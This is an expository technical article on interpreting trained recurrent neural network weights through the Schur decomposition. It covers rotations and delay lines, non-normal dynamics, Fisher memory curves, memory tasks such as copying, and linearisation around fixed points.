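# Reading trained recurrent weights through the Schur decomposition

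## Recurrent weights, rotations and delay lines

A recurrent neural network is a neural network that takes in a sequence one element at a time and keeps what it needs of the past in a list of numbers, the hidden state. Each number in the list is the activity of one unit. At every time step the network computes a new hidden state from the old one and the latest input:

```
h(t+1) = φ(W h(t) + U x(t+1) + b)
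```

The hidden state h(t) is a column of N numbers, one per unit. The matrix U feeds the input x(t+1) into the units, b gives each unit a constant offset, and φ is a nonlinear function applied to each unit separately, often tanh, which maps any number into the range between −1 and 1. The recurrent weight matrix W is N×N, and its entry in row i and column j is the strength with which unit j drives unit i one step later. Training adjusts W, U, b and a readout matrix that turns the hidden state into an output, and all four stay fixed afterwards.

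A recurrent network stores past inputs only in its hidden state h, which the recurrent weight matrix W carries from each step to the next. A network that can repeat a phone number after a pause must therefore preserve the digits through many multiplications by W. The state can rotate among a fixed set of directions, so that the same content keeps returning, or it can move along a chain of directions, one link per step, until the content is lost at the end.

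### Why the entries of W are hard to read

An entry of W describes one connection over one step. Over two steps, unit j influences unit i through every unit k, and the total effect is the sum of w(i,k)·w(k,j) over all k. Over t steps there are N^(t−1) such routes, so a network of 100 units has 10^18 of them over ten steps. Some are positive and some negative, and memory depends on what remains after they cancel.

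Cancellation can be complete even in a very small matrix:

```
W = [ −½   ½ ]
    [ −½   ½ ]
```

W multiplied by itself is the zero matrix, so any starting state is gone after two steps, even though both units drive themselves and each other. This happens because W turns the pattern (−1, 1) into the pattern (1, 1), and turns (1, 1) into zero. The matrix is therefore a chain of two patterns, each involving both units.

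Comparing two networks entry by entry is no easier, because the numbering of the units is arbitrary. Two networks that behave identically can have weight matrices whose rows and columns are in a different order. If φ were absent, one could also rotate the whole coordinate system, adjusting U and the readout to match, without changing the output. A tanh network does not have that freedom, because tanh acts on each unit separately. *Task-Restricted Symmetries in Recurrent Weight Space* (Dräger, 2026) gives the arbitrary numbering as the reason raw coordinates are a poor basis for comparing training runs.

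### Memory as repeated multiplication

The simplest way to see what W contributes is to drop φ and the offset b. The update becomes h(t+1) = W h(t) + U x(t+1), and writing it out from the first step gives

```
h(t) = W^t h(0) + W^(t−1) U x(1) + W^(t−2) U x(2) + … + U x(t)
```

An input at time k leaves the trace W^(t−k) U x(k) at time t. How long the trace lasts and what form it takes depend on the powers of W.

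Dropping φ is a good approximation only when activity is small. For example, tanh(0.1) is 0.0997, but tanh(2) is 0.96.

Eigenvectors make powers of W easy to compute. An eigenvector of W is a direction v that W only rescales, so that Wv = λv, where λ is the eigenvalue. Applying W t times multiplies v by λ^t. With λ = 0.9, a state along v keeps 35% of its size after ten steps and about 0.5% after fifty. With λ = 0.99, it keeps 61% after fifty.

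Eigenvalues can also be complex numbers, and a complex number has a length and a direction. Write λ = a + ib as r·e^(iθ). The modulus r = √(a² + b²) is the factor by which the state grows or decays per step, and the angle θ is the rotation per step. After t steps the factor is r^t and the total rotation is tθ. A positive real eigenvalue has θ = 0. A negative one has θ = 180°, so the state changes sign at every step. (The angle has to come from the position of the point (a, b) in the plane and not from the inverse tangent of b/a alone, as the textbook chapter *Complex Eigenvalues* warns. For λ = −√3 + i the inverse tangent gives −30°, while the true angle is 150°.)

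A real matrix has no real vector that it multiplies by a complex number, so the rotation needs a plane to happen in. Complex eigenvalues of a real matrix come in pairs, a + ib and a − ib, and each pair belongs to one plane. If the complex eigenvector for a + ib is x + iy, with x and y real vectors, then separating real and imaginary parts of the eigenvector equation gives

```
W x = a x − b y
W y = b x + a y
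```

Both results are combinations of x and y, so a state that starts in their plane stays there. The state spirals in towards zero if r is below 1 and spirals out if r is above 1. If r is 1, it circulates forever, completing a turn every 360°/θ steps. This path is generally an ellipse, because x and y need not be perpendicular or equally long.

### Normal and non-normal matrices

Eigenvalues describe each eigenvector separately. Whether they also describe the network as a whole depends on the angles between the eigenvectors.

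A matrix is normal if it has a full set of mutually perpendicular eigenvectors, where the eigenvectors may be complex. An equivalent test needs no eigenvectors: W is normal exactly when W W^T = W^T W, with W^T the transpose, the matrix whose rows are the columns of W. For a normal matrix one can split any state into perpendicular parts c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ + …, with each v of length 1, and Pythagoras' theorem gives the length of the state at every later time:

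```
‖W^t h‖² = r₁^(2t) |c₁|² + r₂^(2t) |c₂|² + …
```

If every modulus is below 1, every term shrinks at every step, and so does the state. *Nonnormal amplification in random balanced neuronal networks* (Hennequin, Vogels and Gerstner, 2012) makes the same point for networks in continuous time, where a stable normal system cannot amplify any starting state, even briefly.

A non-normal matrix lacks a perpendicular set, and then the sum above no longer holds. Take

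```
W = [ 0.9   1  ]
    [  0   0.8 ]
```

Its eigenvalues are 0.9 and 0.8, so every state eventually decays. Its eigenvectors are (1, 0) and (−10, 1), which point in nearly opposite directions. The state (0, 1) is ten times the first eigenvector plus the second, two large vectors that nearly cancel. Because they decay at different rates, they stop cancelling, and after t steps the first coordinate is 10·(0.9^t − 0.8^t). The length of the state rises from 1 to 2.7 at the sixth step and does not drop below 1 until the twenty-second. The eigenvalues alone do not show this initial growth.

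### A rotation and a chain

Two small matrices show the pure forms of the two kinds of memory. The first turns the plane by 90 degrees:

```
R = [ 0  −1 ]
    [ 1   0 ]
```

Put a pulse of size 1 into the first unit, so that the state is (1, 0). The next four states are

```
(0, 1)   (−1, 0)   (0, −1)   (1, 0)
```

The pulse returns to where it started every four steps. The eigenvalues of R are i and −i. Their modulus is 1, so nothing decays, and their angles are ±90°, so a full turn takes four steps. R is normal because R R^T and R^T R are both the identity matrix. Here the eigenvalues fully determine how the network affects the length and timing of the pulse.

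The second matrix connects three units in a row:

```
C = [ 0  0  0 ]
    [ 1  0  0 ]
    [ 0  1  0 ]
```

Unit 1 drives unit 2, unit 2 drives unit 3, and unit 3 drives nothing. A pulse in unit 1 goes through the states

```
(1, 0, 0)   (0, 1, 0)   (0, 0, 1)   (0, 0, 0)
```

and the network is empty after three steps. This is a delay line. If a new input x arrives at unit 1 at every step, the three units hold the last three inputs side by side, newest first, and the inputs do not mix.

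All three eigenvalues of C are zero. The 3×3 zero matrix has the same eigenvalues but wipes out any state in a single step, so eigenvalues alone don't distinguish the two. C is non-normal because C C^T has the diagonal 0, 1, 1 and C^T C has the diagonal 1, 1, 0. Its only eigenvector direction is (0, 0, 1), which represents activity in the last unit, where the pulse is one step from disappearing. Kerg, Goyette and colleagues (2019), in *Non-normal Recurrent Neural Network (nnRNN)*, explain this sudden end by the triangular shape of such matrices. Each multiplication clears another diagonal of entries, so for N units the Nth power of the matrix is zero. If the links have a strength other than 1, the pulse grows or shrinks by that factor at each link, but it still disappears at the third step.

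### The Schur form

R and C are easy to read because someone wrote them down in convenient coordinates. The matrix of halves near the start is just as much a chain as C, and it does not look like one. What a trained matrix calls for is a way to find coordinates in which rotations look like R and chains look like C. The Schur theorem guarantees that such coordinates exist for any real square matrix, and that they can be perpendicular:

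```
W = Q (B + T) Q^T
```

Q is an orthogonal matrix, so its columns are mutually perpendicular and have length 1. These columns are the Schur modes, and each is a pattern of activity across the units. B is block-diagonal, with a 1×1 block for each real eigenvalue and a 2×2 block for each complex-conjugate pair. T is strictly block-upper-triangular, so its nonzero entries lie only above and to the right of the blocks of B.

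The proof also shows where T comes from. UCLA's course notes *The Schur decomposition* argue that every real matrix maps at least one line or plane into itself: the line along a real eigenvector, or the plane of x and y for a complex pair. Perpendicular directions in that line or plane become the first modes. Everything perpendicular to it forms a smaller space. W maps a state in this smaller space partly back into the space and partly into the first modes. The part of W that maps the smaller space into itself is a smaller matrix, to which the same argument applies, and so on until no dimensions remain. The part that maps into earlier modes is T.

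To use the form, describe the state by its amount of each mode, g = Q^T h. Without input, and with i and j counting blocks, the update is

```
g_i(t+1) = B_i g_i(t) + (sum over j > i of T_ij g_j(t))
```

B_i acts on what is already in block i, and T_ij adds input from a later block j. No term carries input from an earlier block to a later one. Because Q is orthogonal, g has the same length as h, so when g grows, the network's state h grows by the same amount. Coordinates built from non-orthogonal eigenvectors do not preserve length in this way.

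Hennequin and colleagues describe the two parts in terms of an imaginary network whose units are the Schur modes. The diagonal part, B, holds all the "loopiness" of the original connections, and T holds the feedforward connections that were hidden in W. The matrix of halves has one such hidden connection. Its Schur modes are (1, 1)/√2 and (−1, 1)/√2, B is zero, and the only nonzero entry in T is a 1 that leads from the second mode to the first.

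For the rotation R there is nothing to do. Q is the identity, B is R itself and T is zero. R is a rotation block with r = 1 and θ = 90°. For the chain C, list the units in reverse order, so that the first mode is unit 3 and the last is unit 1. Then B is zero and

```
T = [ 0  1  0 ]
    [ 0  0  1 ]
    [ 0  0  0 ]
```

Content enters at the third mode, moves to the second, then to the first, and is lost. This backward order is a convention. Kerg and colleagues and Hennequin and colleagues both put T below the diagonal, so content flows from the first mode to the last. Reversing the order of the modes turns one version into the other. The letters also differ between papers. Kerg and colleagues write V for the recurrent matrix, P for Q and Λ for B. Dräger keeps the couplings above the diagonal but names them N, and uses T for the whole middle matrix.

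T is also closely tied to normality. In the complex version of the Schur form, where the diagonal holds single complex eigenvalues and no 2×2 blocks, a matrix is normal if and only if the part above the diagonal is zero, as Higham (2022), in *What Is a Schur Decomposition?*, states. The real version needs a further condition, because a 2×2 block can be non-normal inside. Consider

```
[  0   −2 ]
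[  ½    0 ]
```

This matrix has the same eigenvalues as R, i and −i, and T is zero because the matrix is a single 2×2 block. But it sends (0, 1) to (−2, 0) and then to (0, −1), so the length of the state alternates between 1 and 2. A real matrix is normal when T is zero and every 2×2 block has equal diagonal entries and off-diagonal entries that are equal in size and opposite in sign. Only blocks of that form rotate the state by θ and scale it by r at each step.

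A trained network rarely has only rotations or only delay lines. Its W may have hundreds of rows, with rotations of many speeds in B and thousands of non-zero couplings in T, and some of those couplings may form a chain while others have no useful effect. Kerg and colleagues reported that the balance between B and T differed between networks trained to copy sequences and networks trained to predict text, which suggests that the form reflects the task. But W acts on every possible state, while a running network visits only those that its inputs and φ allow, so W alone may not be enough to tell which kind of dynamics the network learned.

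## What rotations and delay lines can remember

A reading of trained weights is easier to judge if we can predict what the network should have learned. Theory gives two opposing predictions. When noise disturbs the units, a delay line can keep far more information about past inputs than any rotation. But rotations need fewer units than a delay line if the network has to repeat a list after a fixed pause and there is no noise.

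### The Fisher memory curve

Ganguli, Huh and Sompolinsky (2008), in *Memory traces in dynamical systems*, worked out how much the state of a noisy linear network reveals about an input from k steps ago. In the notation of Orhan and Pitkow (2019), in *Improved Memory in Recurrent Neural Networks with Sequential Non-Normal Dynamics*, a single number s(t) enters the network at each step along a fixed direction v:

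```
h(t) = W h(t−1) + v s(t) + z(t)
```

The vector v has length 1, and z(t) is Gaussian noise, independent in every unit and at every step, with variance 1. An input from k steps ago has become W^k v s(t−k). Noise from k steps ago has gone through the same multiplications and become W^k z(t−k). The noise from all past steps adds up to a random vector with covariance matrix

```
C = I + W W^T + W² (W²)^T + W³ (W³)^T + …
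```

The diagonal of C holds the noise variance of each unit, and the other entries record how the noise in one unit goes together with the noise in another. The sum is finite only if every eigenvalue modulus is below 1. The Fisher memory curve sets the trace of the input against this noise:

```
J(k) = v^T (W^k)^T C^(−1) W^k v
```

Here W^k v is the trace that an input of size 1 leaves after k steps, and C^(−1) gives more weight to directions with little noise. J(k) is the Fisher information in the current state about that input, which measures how much the probabilities of the possible states shift when the input changes. If all the other inputs are known, the best unbiased estimate of s(t−k) has variance 1/J(k), so with J(k) = 0.01 the estimate is typically off by 10. The sum of J(k) over all k is the network's total memory.

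Now let W be a rotation that loses a little at each step, W = √a·O, with O orthogonal and a below 1. Then W^k (W^k)^T is a^k times the identity, and the noise covariance is (1 + a + a² + …) times the identity, or I/(1−a). The trace W^k v has squared length a^k. Therefore

```
J(k) = a^k (1 − a)
```

and the sum over all k is (1−a)/(1−a) = 1. With a = 0.5, half of the memory concerns the newest input. With a = 0.99 the memory reaches back much further, but no single input gets more than 0.01.

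The same total holds for every stable normal matrix. The vector v is a sum of perpendicular eigenvectors with coefficients c₁, c₂ and so on, whose squared sizes add up to 1. Each eigenvector acts as a separate one-dimensional network with a = r_i², so J(k) is the sum of |c_i|² r_i^(2k) (1 − r_i²), and its total over k is the sum of |c_i|², which is 1. Ganguli, in *Fisher information, compressed sensing, and the origins of sequence memory*, a talk on this work, describes normal networks as able only to redistribute the input's signal-to-noise ratio over time. The formula does not depend on the angles θ, so a network that rotates quickly has the same Fisher memory curve as one that does not rotate, if their moduli are the same.

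For an arbitrary stable matrix, the total can be as high as N, the number of units. Adding the totals for N perpendicular input directions v gives the trace of C^(−1)C, which is N, because the N products v v^T sum to the identity. No direction can have a negative total, so none can have a total above N. The average over the directions is 1 for every stable matrix. Every direction has a total of exactly 1 when the matrix is normal, but some have more and others less when it is non-normal.

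### Why a chain can hold more

Take a delay line of N units in which every link has weight w, and feed the input into the first unit. After k steps the pulse sits in unit k+1 with size w^k. That unit has collected noise from itself and from the k units before it, and nothing older, because there is nothing further upstream. With a = w², its noise variance is 1 + a + … + a^k, and

```
J(k) = a^k (a − 1) / (a^(k+1) − 1)      for k = 0, …, N−1
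```

For w = 1 this becomes 1/(k+1). From k = N onwards J(k) is zero, since the pulse has left the chain.

If w is below 1, the same expression equals a^k (1 − a)/(1 − a^(k+1)), which is the rotation's formula divided by 1 − a^(k+1). This denominator accounts for the chain's entire advantage. The pulse shrinks at the same rate in both networks, but the rotation loses old noise only through decay, while the chain also pushes it out at the end.

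If w is above 1, every link in the chain amplifies a pulse that starts at the first unit, which no stable normal matrix can do. Noise that enters halfway down passes through only half as many links, so it grows less. With w = 1.05 and N = 100, a pulse of size 1 reaches the last unit with size 125, where the noise has a standard deviation of 411. With w = 1, the pulse arrives with size 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 10, so the ratio of pulse to noise is about a third as large.

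| Network of 100 units | J(0) | J(9) | J(99) | J(100) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation, a = 0.99 | 0.010 | 0.009 | 0.004 | 0.004 | 1 |
| Chain, w = 0.95 | 1 | 0.060 | 0.000004 | 0 | 3.03 |
| Chain, w = 1 | 1 | 0.100 | 0.010 | 0 | 5.19 |
| Chain, w = 1.05 | 1 | 0.149 | 0.093 | 0 | 12.1 |

The value a = 0.99 gives a scaled rotation its largest possible J(99), and the chain with w = 1.05 still has 25 times as much. The totals for the three chains agree with those in the supplement of Kerg and colleagues. (Anyone who checks them there should know that the paper uses α both for the link weight w and for its square. The formula needs the square. Putting 1.05 into it instead of 1.1025 gives 8.3.)

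How the total grows with N also depends on w. For w = 1 the total is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N, which grows like the logarithm of N. For w below 1 it levels off, and for w above 1 each extra unit adds about 1 − 1/w², so the total grows in proportion to N. With w = 2, each unit adds about 0.75 and 100 units give a total of about 75, but the pulse leaves the chain about 6·10^29 times larger than it entered.

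A unit with a tanh cannot carry activity like that. Ganguli and colleagues found that saturating units limit the total to about the square root of N. A chain that fans out can reach this limit. Ganguli's talk describes one in which layer k has about k units and each connection to the next layer has a strength of about 1/k, so the signal spreads over more and more units instead of growing within any of them. A chain with 135 layers needs about 9,000 units and holds a sequence for 135 steps.

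A linear network can sometimes remember more than a pure chain does. Ganguli's talk bounds the memory of any network by that of a delay line in which the signal grows by the same amount at each step, so a network that amplifies more can remember more. Kerg and colleagues let each unit in the chain also feed itself with weight 0.2. The totals for w = 0.95, 1 and 1.05 rose to 12.0, 16.2 and 20.5, and some memory remained after step 100. In Schur form, this network has eigenvalues of 0.2 in B and the chain in T, so an analyst who expects a working delay line to have eigenvalues of exactly zero would miss it.

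### Chains inside recurrent networks

Goldman (2009), in *Memory without feedback in a neural network*, showed that delay lines can exist inside ordinary recurrent networks, not only where someone has wired units in a row. Earlier work had suggested that activity outlasts a stimulus only if units keep exciting each other through positive feedback, which in the terms used here requires an eigenvalue close to 1. Goldman's alternative is a sequence of network states, each passing its activity to the next. A state can be a pattern over many units, so the units may excite each other even though the patterns form a one-way chain. The matrix of halves in the previous section is the smallest example.

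A chain can produce a steady output while a pulse moves along it, so a steady output does not prove that the network has an eigenvalue near 1. Suppose a pulse moves down a chain with w = 1 and the readout sums all the units. The output is 1 at every step until the pulse leaves the end of the chain. If inputs keep arriving, the output is the sum of the last N inputs, so the network integrates its input over that window. With w = 0.95 the pulse shrinks as it moves, but a readout that multiplies unit k+1 by 1/0.95^k keeps the output constant. A readout can't do the same for a single unit that feeds itself with weight 0.95, because the readout weight is fixed while the loss grows with time.

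Real triangular parts are messier than a chain, with couplings that skip one or more links. Proposition 1 of Kerg and colleagues addresses these. It covers any strictly triangular matrix that has the same weight w on every link between neighbouring modes, with the input entering at the first mode in the direction of flow. One can write such a matrix as a delay line D times a second triangular matrix A with ones on its diagonal. Let σ be the largest singular value of A, the most by which A can stretch any vector. Then

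```
         a^k (a − 1)            1
J(k) ≥ ─────────────── · ──────────────
         a^(k+1) − 1      σ^(2(N−1))
```

The proof treats signal and noise separately. After k steps, the part of the pulse that has travelled only through neighbouring links has the same position and size, w^k, as in the delay line. The skipping couplings add activity further along the chain, which cannot lower the bound. The noise variance in any direction is at most σ^(2(N−1)) times its value in the delay line. For the delay line itself, σ is 1 and the bound is exact.

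But the exponent makes the guarantee weak. With 100 units and σ = 1.01, the proposition guarantees only a seventh of the delay line's memory. Kerg and colleagues also computed an example in which every entry beyond the links is 0.005, and for w = 1 the total rose slightly, from 5.19 to 5.30. In that example σ is above 1.24, so the proposition guarantees less than one part in 10^18 of the delay line's memory. The computed curves are therefore much better evidence than the proposition is for the claim that small extra couplings leave a delay line intact. So in a trained network, a T full of small entries may still contain a good delay line.

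### Copying a list by rotation

The Fisher memory curve concerns one pulse in a noisy network. In the copy task, the network instead reads S symbols from an alphabet of K, one per step. It then sees L−1 blanks and a delimiter, followed by S more blanks, during which it has to output the S symbols in order. The correct output at all earlier steps is a blank. Each symbol is therefore due S+L steps after it arrived.

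Henaff, Szlam and LeCun (2016), in *Recurrent Orthogonal Networks and Long-Memory Tasks*, wrote down weights that solve this task by rotation. Their network is linear from one state to the next. (They write V for the recurrent matrix, W for the readout and T for the delay L.) It works as follows:

1. The hidden state consists of m planes and one extra unit. For each plane, draw a whole number l at random between 1 and S+L, and let W rotate the plane by 360°·l/(S+L) per step. After S+L steps a plane has made l full turns. The planes move at different speeds, but they all return to their starting positions together.
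2. Each symbol of the alphabet gets a random vector u of length 1, spread over all the planes. When the symbol arrives, the input weights add u to the state. After the whole list has arrived, the state is the sum of S such vectors, each rotated once for every step since its arrival.
3. During the wait, blanks add nothing to the planes, which keep turning. The extra unit has a self-connection of 1 and works as a counter. The S symbols together lower it by 1, and each blank lowers it by another 1. While the counter is negative the readout favours the blank.
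4. The delimiter raises the counter by S+L+1. This makes it positive for the remaining steps and suppresses the blank output.
5. One step later, the first symbol has been through exactly S+L rotations and is back at its original u. The readout compares the state with the u of every symbol and picks the best match. The other symbols are still partway through their turns, so they match nothing in particular. At the next step the first symbol has turned away and the second one is back.

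The method depends on step 5, where the S−1 rotated vectors must not drown out the one that has returned. The returning symbol contributes 1 to its own match. Henaff and colleagues estimate that the others contribute a random amount with a variance of about (S−1)/m. For a list of ten symbols and 128 planes, the variance is 0.07 and the standard deviation is 0.27. In 500 trials per setting with 128 planes and a delay of 500, the success rate fell as the list and the alphabet grew. The length of the delay made little difference.

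The construction has a small error. The delimiter suppresses the blank immediately, but the first symbol returns only at the next step, so the network gives one wrong output in between. An extra unit that passes the delimiter to the counter one step later would fix this.

The recurrent matrix is already in Schur form. Q is the identity, B contains m rotation blocks and a single 1, and T is zero. Every eigenvalue has modulus 1, and every angle is a multiple of 360°/(S+L). If the angles were evenly spaced, the rotations would form a ring. A random orthogonal matrix is close to this form in suitable coordinates, so training only has to adjust its angles slightly to reach the right multiples. Henaff and colleagues trained 80-unit networks from a random orthogonal start, and these solved the task almost immediately, whereas networks that started from the identity matrix never solved it.

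The result was reversed on the adding problem, in which the network reads a long series of numbers and outputs the sum of the two that are marked. Networks started from the identity learned quickly, while those started from random orthogonal matrices took very long or failed. One unit with a self-connection of 1 is enough to solve the problem, if the input weights let a number in only when it is marked. A rotation would move the first number out of its original direction before the second arrived. The solutions for copying and adding both have T = 0 and moduli of 1, so they have the same total Fisher memory. They differ only in their angles, which are spread around the circle for copying and all zero for adding.

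The copying solution also depends on a fixed delay, because W sets the period of the planes. Henaff and colleagues tried a version in which the delimiter comes at a random time, for which they knew of no solution of bounded size. None of their networks with linear recurrence beat chance on it, even with a delay of only 100 steps. An LSTM, a recurrent network with gates that control what it stores and erases, solved it.

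### Noise, input direction and task

Without noise, the advantage of the chain largely disappears. A linear network's memory capacity is how well a linear readout can recover each past input, summed over all delays. Ballarin, Grigoryeva and Ortega (2025) note in *Memory capacity of nonlinear recurrent networks* that for noiseless linear networks this capacity equals the rank of the matrix with columns v, Wv, W²v and so on. With random weights the rank is almost surely as high as it can be, so a rotation and a delay line can have the same capacity.

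Rotations can even remember further back than a delay line if noise is negligible and most inputs are zero. A delay line of N units forgets each input after N steps. Ganguli and Sompolinsky's *Short-term memory in neuronal networks through dynamical compressed sensing* studies networks that hold more inputs than they have units. Many input histories then lead to the same state, but if few inputs were nonzero, one can often find the true history by choosing, among those that fit the state, the one with the smallest sum of absolute values. For this to work, inputs from different times must leave traces in the state that look random and unrelated. According to Ganguli's talk, a scaled orthogonal matrix produces such traces, but a random Gaussian matrix does not. If a fraction f of the inputs is nonzero, the number of steps the network can remember scales as N/(f log(1/f)), which is nearly 8N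 for f = 0.04.

Most trained networks run without added noise, so it may seem that the Fisher memory curve has little to say about them. Orhan and Pitkow give two reasons why it does. Training itself is noisy, through the random choice of examples and sometimes through deliberate disturbance of the units. And φ has an effect similar to noise. They asked how well a linear readout could recover the first input from the state of a 100-unit network at step 100. In a noiseless linear network recovery was perfect. With noise, the chain did better than an orthogonal network. With a nonlinear φ and no noise, the chain again did better. In a chain of three units with link weight 1, the state after three inputs is

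```
φ(s(3))      φ(φ(s(2)))      φ(φ(φ(s(1))))
```

The nonlinearity φ distorts each input separately. But if W is the identity and every unit receives the input with weight 1, all three units hold the same value, φ(φ(φ(s(1)) + s(2)) + s(3)), so no linear readout can separate the inputs.

Even a perfect chain remembers little of an input that enters near its end. In the 100-unit delay line with w = 1, the total is 5.19 for an input into the first unit, 0.71 for unit 50 and 0.01 for the last unit. Ganguli and colleagues therefore require the input connections to match the architecture. In a trained network, a chain in T counts as memory only if the input matrix U feeds the modes at the start of the chain. For a normal matrix, the total is the same for every input direction.

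The task alone does not settle the matter either. Dobson and Ragni (2026), in *Temporal Rank in Recurrent Neural Networks*, replaced a network's trained recurrent weights with a fixed delay line and trained only the rest. The delay line had eight units for each time step in the sequence. On the copy task with ten symbols, this network succeeded at delays of 100 and 250. An orthogonal network of the same size came close at 100 before falling back to guessing, and never beat guessing at 250. Henaff and colleagues used a linear recurrence, whereas Dobson and Ragni applied a nonlinear φ at every step, which may explain why the two results seem to conflict. Kerg and colleagues, whose orthogonal networks also learned to copy, call the choice of φ critical for this task and used one that starts out as the identity. The delay line's success required a much larger network, with 960 units at a delay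 of 100, compared with the 80 used by Henaff and colleagues.

Orhan and Pitkow compared starting points on a copy task of 500 steps, using 100 units and a nonlinear φ. They counted a run as successful if its error fell below half that of guessing. All 594 runs that started from a scaled orthogonal matrix failed, as did all 594 that started from a scaled identity matrix. Of the 462 runs that started from a delay line, 46 succeeded. A delay line of 100 units is empty after 100 steps, but each symbol in this task has to last for 490, so the networks that learned to copy can't have kept the delay line they started with.

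## Choosing which matrix to analyse

The predictions in the previous section apply to networks that multiply the state by the same matrix at every step. This condition fails when φ is nonlinear, because the effect of a small change in the state depends on how active the units are. Gated networks have several recurrent matrices, and layered ones have at least one per layer. Every square matrix has a Schur form, so the analyst first has to decide which matrix describes the behaviour in question.

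### The Jacobian

Suppose the state h(t) changes by a small amount δ. The total input to the units, a = W h(t) + U x(t+1) + b, then changes by Wδ. Unit i multiplies its share of this change by φ′(a_i), the slope of φ at its current input. With D for the diagonal matrix of these slopes, the change one step later is

```
δ(t+1) = D W δ(t),      D = diag(φ′(a))
```

The Jacobian J = DW gives the linear approximation of the network around a given state, where D is the diagonal matrix of the units' slopes at that state. For tanh, the slope is 1 − h², where h is the unit's new activity. A silent unit has slope 1, a unit at 0.5 has slope 0.75, and a unit at 0.866 has slope 0.25.

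D multiplies each row of W by one slope. If all the slopes are equal, J has the same Schur modes as W and everything else shrinks by a common factor. Unequal slopes change the form itself. Take the 90-degree rotation R, with slope 1 for the first unit and 0.25 for the second:

```
W = [ 0  −1 ]        D W = [ 0     −1 ]
    [ 1   0 ]              [ 0.25   0 ]
```

The weight matrix W is normal, but the matrix DW, which governs the dynamics, is not. The eigenvalues of DW are ±0.5i, so if it were normal, it would halve the length of every state at each step. Instead, it sends (0, 1) to (−1, 0), which has the same length, and then to (0, −0.25). Henrici's index d measures this departure from normality. It is the square root of the difference between the squared Frobenius norm (the sum of the squared entries) and the sum of the squared eigenvalue moduli, and it is zero for normal matrices. For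 DW, d = √(1.0625 − 0.5) = 0.75.

If the weights are 1.9 times as strong and the slopes stay the same, W has eigenvalues ±1.9i and DW has eigenvalues ±0.95i. If W alone governed the dynamics, the state would nearly double at every step. Under the Jacobian DW, the state can nearly double once, from (0, 1) to (−1.9, 0), and then decays.

Unequal slopes also affect chains. In the delay line C, they change only the strength of the links. But the matrix of halves from the first section is a chain only because its entries cancel, and unequal slopes prevent that. With slopes of 1 and 0.5, its eigenvalues become 0 and −0.25, so the network's activity no longer reaches zero after two steps.

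The analysis can also follow the input a to each unit instead of its output h. The Jacobian is then WD, in which the slopes multiply the columns of W instead of its rows. Pagan, Valente and colleagues (2023), in *Brief technical note on linearizing recurrent neural networks*, show that around a fixed point WD and DW have the same eigenvalues and describe the same trajectories, with D converting those of a into those of h. But their eigenvectors differ, and the size of T can differ too. If unit 1 drives unit 2 with weight 1 and the slopes are again 1 and 0.25, the coupling is 0.25 in DW and 1 in WD. Two analyses are therefore comparable only if both use the same variable.

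### Fixed points

J differs from state to state, so an analyst needs a reason to prefer one state over another. Sussillo and Barak (2012), in *Opening the Black Box*, proposed fixed points, the states that the network maps to themselves, and slow points, where it barely moves. For a network that runs in steps, *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026) gives the search as minimising

```
q(h) = ½ ‖F(h, x) − h‖²
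```

where F is the network's update and x a constant input. The search starts from many states that the network visited during the task. Just running the network until it stops would find only stable fixed points and miss saddles, which attract the state from most directions and repel it along a few.

Sussillo and Barak trained a network of 1,000 units to remember three bits, using input pulses to set each bit to +1 or −1. They searched for fixed points from 600 starting states and found 26. Eight were stable, one for each combination of bits. Saddles with a single unstable direction lay between the stable points, and the network's state passed close to one of these saddles when a bit flipped.

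Training changed only the readout weights of this network, and its three outputs feed back into the units. The matrix that acts on the state is therefore the stored recurrent matrix, which is random, plus the product of the feedback and readout weights. Analysing the stored matrix alone would miss everything the network learned, because all of it is in that product.

Linearisation can also work when the state is not close to a fixed point. A second network of 200 units produced sine waves at 51 frequencies, and its state circled each fixed point at a distance. The Jacobian at the fixed point still predicted the frequency in all 51 cases. In a check worth copying, Sussillo and Barak verified that the linear term in the expansion of the network's update was at least twice as large as the quadratic term along these paths.

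*Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026) cites the Hartman–Grobman theorem, under which a network near a fixed point behaves qualitatively like its linearisation, provided that no eigenvalue has modulus 1. But a network that holds information by rotation needs eigenvalues with moduli at or near 1, where the theorem's guarantee is weakest. For example, a single tanh unit with a self-connection of 1 has a Jacobian of 1 at rest, so the linear model keeps any value forever, but the real unit, started at 1, falls to about 0.12 after a hundred steps.

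### When the raw weights are good enough

With no input and no offset, every unit in a tanh network at rest has a slope of 1, so the Jacobian J equals W. If no unit's activity exceeds 0.3 in magnitude, every slope is at least 0.91 and each entry of J is within 9% of the entry in W. ReLU units, which pass on positive inputs and output zero otherwise, have slopes of 1 or 0, so their Jacobian is W with the rows of the silent units set to zero. If the recurrence is linear, as in the copying networks of Henaff and colleagues, J equals W in every state.

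Models of neurons often run in continuous time, where the activity leaks away at some rate c while W feeds it. The linearised matrix is then W − cI, and a simulation with time step Δ multiplies the state by I + Δ(W − cI), as *Analysing Rescaling, Discretisation, and Linearisation in RNNs for Neural System Modelling* (2023) derives. In Schur form this is

```
Q ( (1 − cΔ) I + ΔB + ΔT ) Q^T
```

The modes are the same as those of W and the couplings are multiplied by Δ, but the angles are different. With c = 1 and Δ = 0.1, the rotation R turns the state by about 6 degrees per step instead of 90.

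Activity in a tanh network stays bounded even when W has eigenvalues outside the unit circle, because tanh saturates. For example, a single unit with a self-connection of 1.5 moves away from zero and settles at 0.858 or −0.858. The slope of tanh at either point is about 0.26, so the Jacobian is about 0.4 and the state is stable. At zero, the slope is 1 and the Jacobian equals W. W therefore describes how the state first moves away from zero, but saturation determines where it settles.

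Jarne (2020), in *Different eigenvalue distributions encode the same temporal tasks in recurrent neural networks*, observed this in tanh networks, most with 50 units, that learned logical operations on input pulses. In more than 70% of the networks trained on AND and XOR, at least three eigenvalues of W lay outside the unit circle, usually a real one and a complex pair. The activity either settled at constant levels or kept oscillating at a frequency that followed the angle of the complex pair. For these networks, the raw weights were a good guide to the possible kinds of activity.

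The recurrent weights W are a poorer guide to a network's dynamics when strong input drives it. Goudar and Buonomano (2017), in *Encoding Sensory and Motor Patterns as Time-Invariant Trajectories in Recurrent Neural Networks*, started from random weights strong enough for chaotic activity and trained a network to write down spoken digits. While a digit was playing, the input partly suppressed the network's own dynamics, and disturbances disrupted the network less than during the writing that followed, even though W was the same in both phases.

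### When the state keeps moving

Some networks never come near a fixed point during their task. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models*, Torre, Viscione and colleagues (2025) trained ReLU networks to turn random input into sequences that switch randomly between hidden states. Each network settled to a single fixed point without input, but with input it moved around closed orbits that the linearisation at that point did not explain. Torre and colleagues therefore computed Jacobians at the states the network visited.

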